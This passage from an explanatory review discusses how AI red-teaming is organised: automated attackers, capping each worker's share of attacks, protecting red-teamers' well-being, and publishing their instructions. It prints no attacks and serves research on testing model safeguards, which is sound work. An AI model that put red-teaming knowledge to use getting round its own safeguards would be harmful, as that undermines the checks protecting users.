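Using AI red-teamers instead of people avoids the question of pay, but the attacks still need to be varied. OpenAI acknowledges that automated red-teamers have typically repeated known tactics or produced new ones that don't work, although its newer method improves on this. Automation also still involves people. Feffer and colleagues used simulated attackers that followed instructions written by people and revised by a machine, and the researchers had to read stories of murder, abuse and self-harm when they reviewed the output.

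### Capping each person's share

A cap would prevent a few people from dominating a dataset, but at a price. Anthropic's 2022 data allow a rough estimate, assuming that the 50 most prolific workers wrote equal amounts and the others did too:

| Maximum attacks per person | Attacks kept | Equivalent number of equal contributors |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 38,961 | 77 |
| 300 | 22,800 | 110 |
| 120 | 13,800 | 200 |

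The strictest cap discards almost two-thirds of the attacks. Some of those would be templates, but the most prolific people may also be the most skilled. A developer can avoid much of this loss by keeping every successful attack for the engineers who repair weaknesses, and applying the cap only when building training sets and calculating success rates. Setting the limit before work starts would be even better, because organisers could spend the money on recruiting more people.

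### Protecting the people who do the work

Pendse and colleagues look to other jobs for ways to protect red-teamers. Actors, for example, have routines for stepping out of a role, called de-roling, and these might help someone who has spent an hour writing as an extremist. Ahmad and colleagues recommend mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent. STAR included rest breaks and chances to opt out.

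These measures are worth adopting to protect people, whatever their effect on the data, but no one has established which of them work for red-teamers. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) calls support from colleagues in similar roles one of the most effective tools, though it also says that researchers still need to validate well-being measures. It warns that monitoring workers' well-being can turn into surveillance, and that a company may fear legal liability if the results are bad. Automation could worsen conditions for the remaining red-teamers by making their work less visible.

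Opt-outs and previews can also leave gaps in the data, because people may skip the worst material. DeepMind's Sparrow project showed that even a preview can upset someone. Recording each skip and passing the item to a willing specialist would get it labeled without exposing the first worker to it further.

Rotation is easier to test than most protections because no rater has to be denied it. A developer could have half its raters switch between disturbing and harmless material every hour and the other half switch every day, keeping total exposure the same. Repeated items would show whether the schedule affects labels. An outside researcher could survey raters about their well-being, so that they don't have to report distress to the company that pays them.

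### Publishing the instructions

Feffer and colleagues argue that developers should publish their instructions because a success rate means little without them. Current practice falls well short of this. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* examined six exercises. Specific harmful examples were published from only three of them, and a full dataset from only one.

The same paper offers a bank of questions for organisers. Before starting, they should ask what incentives the participants have and what blind spots the team might share. During the work, they should record the instructions, time limits and tools. Afterwards, they should state who can read the findings, justify anything they withhold, and name the person responsible for fixing the problems. The questions cover most of the conditions that can bias the data, but they are still a proposal, and the researchers call for them to be evaluated.

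Secrecy is sometimes justified, and Ahmad and colleagues warn that revealing a little-known way around a model's safeguards can help people misuse it. This is a strong reason to withhold successful attacks but a weaker reason to withhold instructions, since most instructions describe a task and a standard. When the text of the instructions is sensitive, Feffer and colleagues suggest describing it along their thirteen dimensions, such as its length and whether it defines harm.

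For STAR, DeepMind published the forms that raters filled in, the hours worked and a complete example of the red-teamers' instructions. It withheld the full list of rules. Another developer can therefore repeat the design with its own rules, but outsiders can't check whether a disputed label followed DeepMind's policy.
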